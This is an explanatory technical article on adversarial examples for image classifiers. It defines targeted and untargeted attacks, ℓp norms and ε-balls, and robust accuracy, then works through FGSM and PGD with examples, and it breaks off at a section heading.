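# Untargeted and targeted adversarial attacks, and the epsilon-ball as a definition of similar inputs

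## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Typically, this is a photograph, say of a panda, with a faint pattern added to the pixels. A person still sees a panda, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now labels the altered version as something else. Images are the best-studied case, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also lists attacks on speech recognition, text models, spam filters and malware detectors.

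Some researchers study adversarial examples to protect a deployed system from a real attacker. Others want to know how badly a model can fail, and an adversary can help by searching for faults that random testing rarely reveals. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs one time in a billion.

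### Images, labels and classifiers

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image h pixels high and w pixels wide becomes a vector x of n = hw numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image needs 3hw numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a dataset that much of this literature uses, has 784 pixels, so it is a point in the 784-dimensional box [0,1]⁷⁸⁴, where most points look like static.

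A classifier f assigns each point one of K labels. In a neural network the last layer produces K raw scores, the logits z₁ … z_K, and the label with the highest logit wins. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "panda", "bear" and "bus" into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which people usually read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so an attacker who wants a different label has to make another logit the largest.

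Calling an output wrong also requires a standard of correctness. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) represents this standard as an oracle O. The true label O(x) is the label that competent people would give to x, or a "garbage" label, written ⊥, if x belongs to none of the K classes. Anyone can run the classifier f on a new point, but finding the value of O there means asking a person, because O stands for human judgement.

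### The broad definition

In the widest sense, an adversarial example is any input x′ that somebody has created such that

$$f(x') \neq O(x').$$

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues for a broad definition of "adversarial example". Goodfellow coined the term, but he concedes that the field has no agreed definition. One of his examples is an unaltered phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a strong vision model tagged only as "material". There was no original picture to compare it with. He counts the photograph as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a setting that would defeat the model.

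He judges errors against correct behaviour, which human perception only approximates, since people also make mistakes and see illusions. He also counts an input as adversarial if the attacker meant it to cause an error, whether or not it does. Otherwise the "error rate on adversarial examples" would be 100% by definition. The formula above is narrower, covering only the attempts that succeed.

The broad definition is hard to use in practice because somebody has to supply O(x′) for every candidate x′. If an attack program tries a hundred altered versions of each picture in a test set of 10,000, people have to look at a million images. When Tramèr and colleagues needed true labels for altered digits, they worked with 100 digits for each way of measuring the change, showed the results to a group of people, and accepted a new label only if more than 70% of the group agreed on it. Automating O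 doesn't solve the problem, because a program that computed O correctly everywhere would already be the perfect classifier, and nobody would need f.

*Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial research into language models, argues that adversarial problems have become harder to define and evaluate because general-purpose systems have no single well-defined task to secure.

### The restricted definition

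The usual way round the oracle is to borrow its answer from somewhere close by. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described this shortcut as a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". One starts from a picture x that already has a true label y, allows only small changes, and takes it that y still holds for the result. In the form that Tramèr and colleagues give it, x′ is an adversarial example for x if

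- the classifier is right about the original: f(x) = O(x) = y;
- the change is small: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε;
- the classifier's label changes: f(x′) ≠ y.

These conditions don't use O(x′), so a computer can check them using the label people gave x when they built the dataset. Papers differ on whether f must classify x correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that some authors require only that f assign x and x′ different labels.

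The restricted definition assumes that a small change keeps the true label, so that O(x′) = O(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. If this holds, every adversarial example x′ under the restricted definition satisfies f(x′) ≠ y = O(x′), so it is also one under the broad definition. If it fails at some x′, a classifier that changes its label there may be right to do so, and a classifier that still outputs y is wrong, but the definition does not count this as an error. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they wrote that imperceptibly tiny changes do "not normally" alter the class of an image. The assumption is safe enough for such changes, but later work often uses much larger values of ε, and Tramèr and colleagues found digits whose true label changes within them.

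The restricted definition also excludes the apple in the mesh bag, which has no original, and hidden voice commands, which are sounds that a speech recogniser picks up as speech and people do not. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, exclude hidden voice commands because they do not resemble the original input. The restricted definition has nevertheless remained in use. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a picture of a panda and a second picture at a very small distance ‖x − x′‖ from it.

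### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a unit, and most work on images takes it from the family of ℓp norms. For a change δ = x′ − x with coordinates δ₁ … δₙ,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p \right)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 1, the ℓp norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit ℓ∞ is the largest single change. ℓ0 counts the coordinates that changed. It is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change does not double its ℓ0 size, but people still call it one.

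Suppose we alter a four-pixel picture, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), in two ways. Version A is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4), which changes two pixels by 0.3 and 0.4 and leaves the other two alone. Version B is (0.45, 0.75, 0.65, 0.65), which changes every pixel by 0.25.

| | Change δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, +0.3, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | (+0.25, +0.25, −0.25, +0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

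The two versions are equally far from x under ℓ2. Version A is closer under ℓ0 and ℓ1, and version B is closer under ℓ∞. So which version is more similar to x depends on the norm. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, declined to say which norm is best and wrote that none of them measures human perception perfectly.

Once the norm is fixed, the ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs at distance ε or less:

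$$B_p(x, \varepsilon) = \{\, x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Attacks on images also keep x′ inside [0,1]ⁿ so that it remains a valid picture. In the example, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 around x contains B but not A, while the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.8 contains A but not B. Despite its name, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube, because each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others. The set is appealing because a computer can quickly check whether an input is in it.

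The ball gives a way to score a classifier. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that f labels correctly at every point of their ε-ball:

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for all } x' \in B_p(x,\varepsilon) \,\big].$$

At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it cannot rise as ε grows. A picture that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation counts as a failure at every radius.

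Nobody can try every point of a ball in 784 dimensions, so researchers run an attack and count the correctly labelled pictures for which it finds no error. Suppose f labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and an attack finds an error in the balls of 400 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%. It may be much lower, because a better attack might find errors in the balls of some of the other 500. For example, defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later wrote three stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried, despite the defence.

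Another score is the average distance from a test picture to its nearest adversarial example, with no fixed radius. Carlini and colleagues give both scores, which are usually intractable to compute exactly.

### What the attacker knows

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. The ε-ball limits the permitted actions. White-box and black-box access are the standard terms for the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute how each logit responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker can at most observe the model's outputs for given inputs.

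Black-box attackers can have very different levels of access. Some see the model's full list of scores, while others see only the winning label. Some can send a limited number of queries, and others can't send any. Goodfellow complains that papers use the term inconsistently and asks researchers to state exactly what access they allow. Biggio and Roli (2017) add in *Wild Patterns* that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows something, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures it was trained on.

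Evaluations of defences normally assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where a system must stay secure even if its design is public. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the converse does not hold.

### Where the terms come from

Attacks on classifiers predate the term "adversarial example". NIST traces them to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping the email readable.

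In 2013 two groups independently began to use gradients, the slopes of a model's output with respect to its input, to find such changes. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) describes an attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detector computes a score g(x) and labels a file malicious if the score is zero or more. The attacker looks for the file with the lowest score within a maximum distance d_max of the original. The attacker aims for a confident error because the defender could catch a file that scores just below zero by lowering the threshold slightly.

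Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label l in advance and looked for the smallest change, in ℓ2, that would make an image classifier output it. In their best-known figure, the classifier labels a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after each is changed in a way that is hard to see. Their comparison with random noise on MNIST suggests that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Designed changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

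A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. Their explanation made ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any single input, the natural norm, and Goodfellow reports that most work up to 2018 used it.

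The word "targeted" took longer to settle. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, sorted attackers by four goals:

- confidence reduction: make the classifier less sure of its label;
- misclassification: change the label to any other;
- targeted misclassification: produce some input, possibly mere speckles, that receives a chosen label;
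- source/target misclassification: alter a given input so that it receives a chosen label.

Later papers used "targeted" in a different sense. Carlini and Wagner's targeted adversarial example starts from a given input, so it belongs under source/target misclassification in the list, and plain misclassification became "untargeted". Biggio and Roli objected that security researchers already used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples, whatever the resulting error, and proposed "error-specific" and "error-generic" instead. These terms did not replace "targeted" and "untargeted". NIST calls an evasion attack targeted if the attacker selects the output class, but it keeps the older security sense in "targeted poisoning", which tampers with training data to cause errors on a few selected samples.

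### Two choices

Any definition that starts from an original input x must specify what counts as success and what counts as similar. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, who gains nothing if the system mistakes him for a random stranger; it has to output the name of someone with access. For a malware writer, similarity means that the altered program still does its work, however many bytes have changed. Formally, the attacker wants an x′ in a set N(x) of inputs similar to x, with f(x′) in a set S of labels. S contains every label except y for an untargeted attack, and only one label t for a targeted attack. Most of the literature on images uses the ε-ball as N(x).

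## What is the formal difference between untargeted and targeted attacks?

An untargeted attack on an input x with true label y succeeds if it produces a similar input x′ with

$$f(x') \neq y.$$

A targeted attack succeeds only if

$$f(x') = t,$$

where t ≠ y is a label that the attacker chose beforehand. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat and the classifier outputs "dog". An untargeted attack has then succeeded, and so has an attack with the target "dog", but an attack with the target "truck" has failed.

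Both conditions have the form f(x′) ∈ S, where S is the set of labels the attacker would accept. S contains only t for a targeted attack and every wrong label for an untargeted one. It can also contain several, but not all, of the wrong labels. For example, an attacker who wants the cat classified as any kind of vehicle has S = {car, truck, ship}.

S can also depend on the true label. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose owner cares about malicious programs that pass as benign, but not about the reverse. S is then {benign} for a malicious program and empty for a benign one. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) extends this idea to many classes with a cost matrix, a table of how much harm each change from one class to another would do. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), Xin, Chen and colleagues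 define S as the set of labels whose cost is above zero for the true class.

We can also write the success condition in terms of the logits. The output lands in S when the highest logit belongs to a label in S:

$$m_S(x') = \max_{k \in S} z_k(x') - \max_{k \notin S} z_k(x') > 0.$$

For a targeted attack this becomes z_t − max_{k≠t} z_k > 0, so t must score higher than every other class. For an untargeted attack it becomes max_{k≠y} z_k − z_y > 0, so only one wrong class needs to score higher than y. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, writes the untargeted condition with a minimum over the wrong classes. This is a slip, because it would require every wrong class to score higher than y.

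### Smallest change and fixed budget

Researchers turn each goal into one of two optimisation problems. The minimum-distance problem asks for the smallest change that achieves the goal:

$$d_S(x) = \min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \in S.$$

We can write d_t(x) for the distance to a single target t, and d_unt(x) for the untargeted distance. The fixed-budget problem sets ε in advance and asks for a success inside the ball:

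$$\text{find } x' \quad \text{with} \quad f(x') \in S \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

One way to solve the fixed-budget problem is to maximize m_S(x′) inside the ball and check whether the result is positive. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, calls the targeted version a "maximum loss attack".

The fixed-budget problem has a solution exactly when d_S(x) ≤ ε. The minimum distances for all the test pictures therefore determine how often a perfect attack succeeds at any budget. If five pictures have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, a perfect attack succeeds on three of them at ε = 0.3 and on four at ε = 0.5. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) plots curves of this kind. For attacks that need a fixed ε, it uses binary search to find the smallest ε that works for each picture.

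The logits of two classes are equal at the boundary between them, so an attack has to go slightly past it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) multiplies its final change by 1.02 for this reason. The extra step can be arbitrarily small, so people treat the distance to the boundary as the minimum distance.

### How the two goals are related

Let R_t be the set of all inputs that the classifier labels t. A classifier gives each input exactly one label, so its output differs from y exactly when it equals one of the wrong labels. The untargeted success region is therefore the union of the targeted ones:

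$$\{x' : f(x') \neq y\} = \bigcup_{t \neq y} R_t.$$

To find the nearest point of a union, one can find the nearest point of each part and keep the closest. Hence

$$d_{\text{unt}}(x) = \min_{t \neq y} d_t(x).$$

The same argument works for any S, with the minimum taken over the labels in S. Removing labels from S therefore either increases d_S or leaves it unchanged.

A classifier is robust to untargeted attacks at x if d_unt(x) > ε. Since d_unt(x) is the smallest of the targeted distances, it is greater than ε exactly when all of them are, so robustness to untargeted attacks is the same as robustness to every possible target. If there are only two classes, untargeted and targeted attacks have the same goal because there is only one wrong label.

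Robustness to one target is a much weaker property than robustness to untargeted attacks. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes. Suppose that, for every photograph, an attacker can reach exactly one of the 999 wrong labels within the ball. A perfect untargeted attack always succeeds, so robust accuracy is zero. A perfect attack on a randomly chosen wrong label succeeds with probability 1/999, or about 0.1%. From the targeted result alone, the classifier could seem almost invulnerable.

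Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones, because an attacker who can force any chosen label can also cause an error. For a defender, stopping every untargeted attack is the stronger result, because it also stops every targeted one. A defence that only stops attacks on one target may leave the others open.

Xin and colleagues prove a similar ordering for certificates, which are proofs that no successful change exists within some radius. They use randomized smoothing, a method that adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of x, classifies each copy with f, and outputs the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_y the share of copies that receive the true label, and p_S the largest share that any label in S receives. If the vote is right about x, no change with an ℓ2 size below

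$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}(p_S)\right]$$

can move it into S, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, let σ be 0.5 and let the true label get 80% of the votes, with 15% for one wrong label and 5% for another. The certified radius is about 0.47 against an untargeted attack and about 0.62 against an attack that targets the label with 5%. Xin and colleagues show that the radius for a single target is always at least as large as the radius for a group that contains it, which is at least as large as the untargeted radius. In practice they have to estimate the shares from a finite number of noisy copies, so their certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

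The equation for d_unt holds for exact distances, but attacks on neural networks usually find only approximate ones. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result. Measurements in Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, illustrate the loss of accuracy. On one MNIST network, a gradient attack needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.288 when it was untargeted, but only 0.211 when it aimed at the wrong class with the highest score. Exact distances for the same pictures could not come out in this order. The untargeted average covers 100 pictures and the targeted one 500, which may account for part of the gap, but the order was the same on all eight of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. (CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes.)

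### When the classifier is already wrong

Some papers require only that the classifier's label changes:

$$f(x') \neq f(x).$$

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls this condition "prediction change". It calls f(x′) ≠ y "corrupted instance" and the broad definition, f(x′) ≠ O(x′), "error region". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use prediction change, as do Weng and colleagues.

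The prediction-change condition, f(x′) ≠ f(x), and the corrupted-instance condition, f(x′) ≠ y, are identical if the classifier is right about x, so that f(x) = y. They differ if it is wrong, for example if it reads a handwritten 7 as a 1. Under the corrupted-instance condition, the unaltered image already counts as a successful attack at distance zero. Under the prediction-change condition, the attacker still has to change the label from 1, and a change that makes the classifier correctly answer 7 counts as a success. Targeted attacks have the same problem if a paper only requires t ≠ f(x), since the attacker may then target the true label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) notes that the corrupted-instance definition avoids having to assume that the classifier is initially correct.

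These choices affect reported numbers. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, the easiest attack requires no change to 20% of the pictures. Dong and colleagues leave out these misclassified pictures when they calculate the success rate of an untargeted attack, but divide by all the test pictures when the attack is targeted. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and an untargeted and a targeted attack each succeed on 400 of the 800 and on none of the other 200. The success rate would be 50% for the untargeted attack (400 of 800) and 40% for the targeted one (400 of 1,000).

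### The distance to another class

For a linear classifier, we can calculate how far away another class is. Each logit has the form z_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is a vector of weights and b_k is a constant. Let k be a wrong class, let m = z_y(x) − z_k(x) be the margin by which the true class leads it, and let v = w_k − w_y. A change δ reduces the lead by v · δ, so k catches up with y when

$$v \cdot \delta \ge m.$$

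The attacker therefore wants the largest possible v · δ for a given size of δ. The dual norm of v is the largest value that v · δ can take when δ has size 1, which is essentially how *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines it. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. In general the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and Hölder's inequality gives

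$$v \cdot \delta \le \|v\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p.$$

If k has caught up, the left side is at least m, so ‖δ‖_p is at least m/‖v‖_q. A change of exactly this size is enough if it points in the best direction. For ℓ2, the best direction is v itself, and the change is δ = m v/‖v‖₂². For ℓ∞, every coordinate moves by the same amount in the direction of the sign of its entry in v, and the change is δ = (m/‖v‖₁) sign(v). The distance to the boundary between y and k is therefore

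$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{dual norm}} = \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\|w_k - w_y\|_q}.$$

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the best change for every p ≥ 1 and credits the result to Melachrinoudis (1997). The formula ignores the limits on pixel values, so the true distance may be larger if some pixels are already at 0 or 1 and cannot move in the required direction.

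The margin measures how far a class's score is behind the predicted class's score, and the dual norm measures how quickly that gap can close per unit of change to the input. A class that is far behind can therefore still be the closest one if its dual norm is large enough. The choice of norm matters most when some classes depend on a few pixels and others on many. For an MNIST digit, the ℓ1 norm of v is √784 = 28 times its ℓ2 norm if v has the same magnitude at all 784 pixels, but the two norms are equal if v is nonzero at only one pixel.

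A similar formula gives a lower bound for neural networks, although they are not linear. Weng and colleagues replace the dual norm with a Lipschitz constant, the largest dual norm of the gradient of z_y − z_k in a ball around x. If z_y exceeds z_k by m at x and the Lipschitz constant is L, then no perturbation smaller than m/L can make z_k equal z_y, as long as m/L is no larger than the ball's radius. The untargeted bound is the smallest of the bounds for the individual classes. The Lipschitz constant of a large network is hard to compute, so they estimate it from the gradients at randomly sampled points. The resulting score, called CLEVER, estimates the lower bound, so it does not prove that the network is robust.

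### An example with three classes

Consider a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three classes with the logits

$$z_A = 1.4, \qquad z_B = 0.5 + x_1, \qquad z_C = x_1 + x_2.$$

At the starting point (0, 0), the logits are 1.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so the classifier outputs A, which we take to be the true label. B's logit is 0.9 below A's and rises only with x₁, while C's is 1.4 below A's but rises with both inputs.

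| Wrong class | Margin | v | Distance under ℓ2 | Distance under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | (1, 0) | 0.9/1 = 0.90 | 0.9/1 = 0.90 |
| C | 1.4 | (1, 1) | 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99 | 1.4/2 = 0.70 |

Under ℓ2, B is the nearest wrong class, and the untargeted distance is 0.90. Under ℓ∞, C is the nearest, at 0.70, although it has the lowest logit of the three. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any coordinate, so once x₁ has moved by 0.7, moving x₂ by 0.7 as well does not increase the distance. Moving x₂ helps an attack reach C but not B. At ε = 0.8 under ℓ∞, an untargeted attack and an attack targeting C can both succeed, but an attack targeting B cannot.

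So far we have compared each wrong class only with A. A targeted attack also requires the target's logit to be higher than the third class's. At (0.9, 0), the nearest point on the boundary between A and B, the logits of A and B are both 1.4 and that of C is 0.9. At (0.7, 0.7), the nearest point on the boundary between A and C, the logits of A and C are both 1.4 and that of B is 1.2. In both cases the third class has the lowest logit, and a tiny step past the boundary produces the target label, so the distances in the table are correct for targeted attacks.

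This check can fail. Suppose we raise C's logit to 0.6 + x₁ + x₂. At (0.9, 0) it is then 1.5, so the classifier outputs C instead of the attacker's target, B. To get B, the attacker also has to lower x₂ to −0.1, which increases the ℓ2 distance from 0.90 to about 0.91. Suppose we instead add a fourth class D, with logit 0.4 + x₁, to the original classifier. The formula gives D a distance of 1.0 under ℓ2, but D's logit is always 0.1 below B's, so the classifier never outputs D and no attack targeting D can succeed.

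For a targeted attack, margin divided by dual norm is only a lower bound on the distance until someone has checked the other classes. An untargeted attack does not need this check, because the output is wrong once any other class has overtaken y. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues can therefore find the exact untargeted distance for a linear classifier by calculating the ratio for each wrong class and taking the smallest.

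### Choosing the target

When researchers test targeted attacks, they have to choose t for each picture. Three common rules are:

- random target: choose any wrong label with equal probability;
- least-likely target: choose the label with the lowest logit at x;
- runner-up target: choose the wrong label with the highest logit at x.

Weng and colleagues use all three. They call the runner-up the "top-2" class and describe it as usually the easiest target.

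Carlini and Wagner instead report an average case, a best case and a worst case for the attacker. The average case uses a random target. For the best and worst cases, they attack every wrong class and report the one that was easiest or hardest to reach. If the distances are exact, the best case is the smallest d_t(x), which equals the untargeted distance, and the worst case is the largest.

The runner-up and least-likely rules use only the logits of the original picture, while the best and worst cases depend on distance. In the three-class example, B is the runner-up and C is the least-likely target. Under ℓ2, B is also the best case and C the worst. Under ℓ∞, C is the best case and B the worst, so an attacker who picked the runner-up would need a change of 0.90, while targeting C would need only 0.70.

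The best and worst cases also take a lot of computation to find when there are many classes, so on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 randomly chosen targets for each picture. Such a sample includes the nearest wrong class only about one time in ten. Their reported best case may therefore be larger than the true untargeted distance, and their worst case may be smaller than the distance to the hardest target.

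### The shape of the success regions

For a linear classifier, each targeted region R_t is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the classifier labels two inputs t, then z_t is the highest logit at both. On the line between them, each logit is a weighted average of its values at the two ends, with the same weights for every class. So z_t is the highest logit along the whole line, and the classifier outputs t there. R_t is the intersection of K − 1 half-spaces, one for each class other than t.

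The untargeted region is a union of these convex sets, and it need not be convex. In the three-class example, the classifier labels the point (1, −1) as B, because the logits of A, B and C there are 1.4, 1.5 and 0. It labels (−1, 3) as C, because the logits are 1.4, −0.5 and 2. Both labels are wrong, so both points are in the untargeted region. Their midpoint, (0, 1), is outside the region, because its logits are 1.4, 0.5 and 1 and the classifier correctly outputs A. With only two classes, the untargeted region is a single half-space, so it is always convex.

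Chan concludes that targeted attacks on linear classifiers are easier to analyse than untargeted ones. In a convex region, a point that is closer to x than all its neighbours in the region is also the closest point overall, but this may not hold in a union of convex regions. For example, under ℓ2, the point (0.7, 0.7) is 0.99 from the start, closer than any other wrongly labelled point near it. An untargeted attack that searched only near that point could stop there and miss the closer boundary with B, at 0.90.

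The attacker can avoid this by solving the problem separately for each wrong class and keeping the best result. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* to build an untargeted attack called MultiTargeted. They proved that it always finds the worst allowed input if the classifier is linear, the set of allowed inputs is convex and the attack can try every wrong class. Every ε-ball with p ≥ 1 is convex, but the decision regions of a neural network generally are not, and the guarantee does not apply to neural networks.

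## How is each kind of attack computed?

A classifier's label is constant within each decision region and changes abruptly at the boundary. A tiny change to an input therefore usually has no effect on the label, and gives the attacker no clue about which way to go. To get one, the attacker optimises a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that stands in for the yes-or-no question of whether the label has changed. The most common choice is cross-entropy, the loss that people also use to train most classifiers. For an input x and a class k it is

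$$J(x,k) = -\log p_k(x) = -z_k(x) + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j(x)}.$$

Cross-entropy is close to zero when the classifier gives k almost all the probability, and it grows as p_k falls. An untargeted attack raises J(x, y), the loss on the true label. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as "undoing training", because training lowers J(x, y). A targeted attack lowers J(x, t), the loss on the target label. Both attacks change the pixels, not the model's weights. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient ∇J, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel.

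### The penalty method

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that produces a target label. The condition f(x + δ) = t is hard to optimise under directly, so they replaced it with a term in the objective:

$$\min_{\delta} \; c\,\|\delta\|_2 + J(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The constant c sets how much weight the formula gives to distance. If c is too large, the best δ is close to zero and the label stays the same. If c is too small, the attack reaches t but changes the picture more than it needs to. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem repeatedly with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that can respect limits on the pixel values, and adjusted c between runs. Because c multiplies the distance, the smallest change comes from the largest c that works, although they describe searching for the smallest.

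### One step along the gradient

The penalty method takes several full optimisations for every picture, which made it too slow for routine use in training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step. They approximated the loss near x by a straight line,

$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(x,y),$$

and asked which δ in the ℓ∞ ball raises it most. As with a linear classifier, the answer is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

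$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. For an ℓ2 ball, the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

The method needs only one gradient. Using it with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got error rates of 99.9% on a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% on a neural network, both undefended. For logistic regression, which has only two classes, the method finds the worst point in the ball exactly, because the loss depends on a single linear score. It raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

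The targeted version steps the other way, down the loss on t:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,t)\big).$$

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes both the untargeted and targeted versions, and uses either a random class or the least likely class as the target. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) gives the reason for choosing the least likely class. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, while the least likely class is usually something very different, such as an aeroplane.

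A single step relies on the slope at x staying accurate out to the edge of the ball. Kurakin and colleagues' results on an undefended ImageNet model suggest that it does not. Under the one-step least-likely attack, the model's accuracy was 27.2% at ε = 8 and 29.5% at ε = 16, with ε measured in pixel levels from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, so the longer step must have missed errors that the shorter one found. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers never to rely on the gradient-sign method alone. They note that Goodfellow and colleagues designed it to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, and that some models resist it only because the gradient at x points in a useless direction.

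### Projected gradient descent

The natural improvement is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The point may then leave the ball, so the attacker moves it back to the nearest point inside. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an untargeted attack in the ℓ∞ ball, each step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big( x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{(k)}, y)\big) \Big),$$

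where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the ball. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but the name has stuck.) A targeted attack subtracts the step and uses J(x, t). In ℓ2, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign.

The projection depends on the norm. For ℓ∞ it clips each pixel separately to the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. For ℓ2 it leaves points inside the ball alone and shrinks any longer change to length ε without altering its direction:

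$$\Pi_\infty(x')_i = \min\big(\max(x'_i,\, x_i-\varepsilon),\, x_i+\varepsilon\big), \qquad \Pi_2(x') = x + \frac{\varepsilon\,(x'-x)}{\max(\varepsilon, \|x'-x\|_2)}.$$

With ε = 0.25, suppose a step moves the earlier four-pixel picture x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.5, 1.2, 0.4). The change is (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0), which has an ℓ2 length of 0.5. The ℓ∞ projection cuts both nonzero entries of the change to 0.25 and gives (0.45, 0.5, 1.15, 0.4). The ℓ2 projection halves them and gives (0.4, 0.5, 1.05, 0.4). The third pixel is still above 1 in both results, so the attacker clips it to 1. This clipping cannot push the point out of the ball, because it only moves pixels closer to their original values.

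Kurakin and colleagues used a version of this attack that starts at x, changes each pixel by one level per step, and runs for 20 steps at ε = 16. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) repeated the attack from many random points in the ball, because a neural network's loss can have many local maxima there and a single run may stop at a poor one. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD.

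This is good evidence that PGD maximises cross-entropy well. Whether a high cross-entropy also means a wrong label depends on the surrogate loss.

### The margin loss

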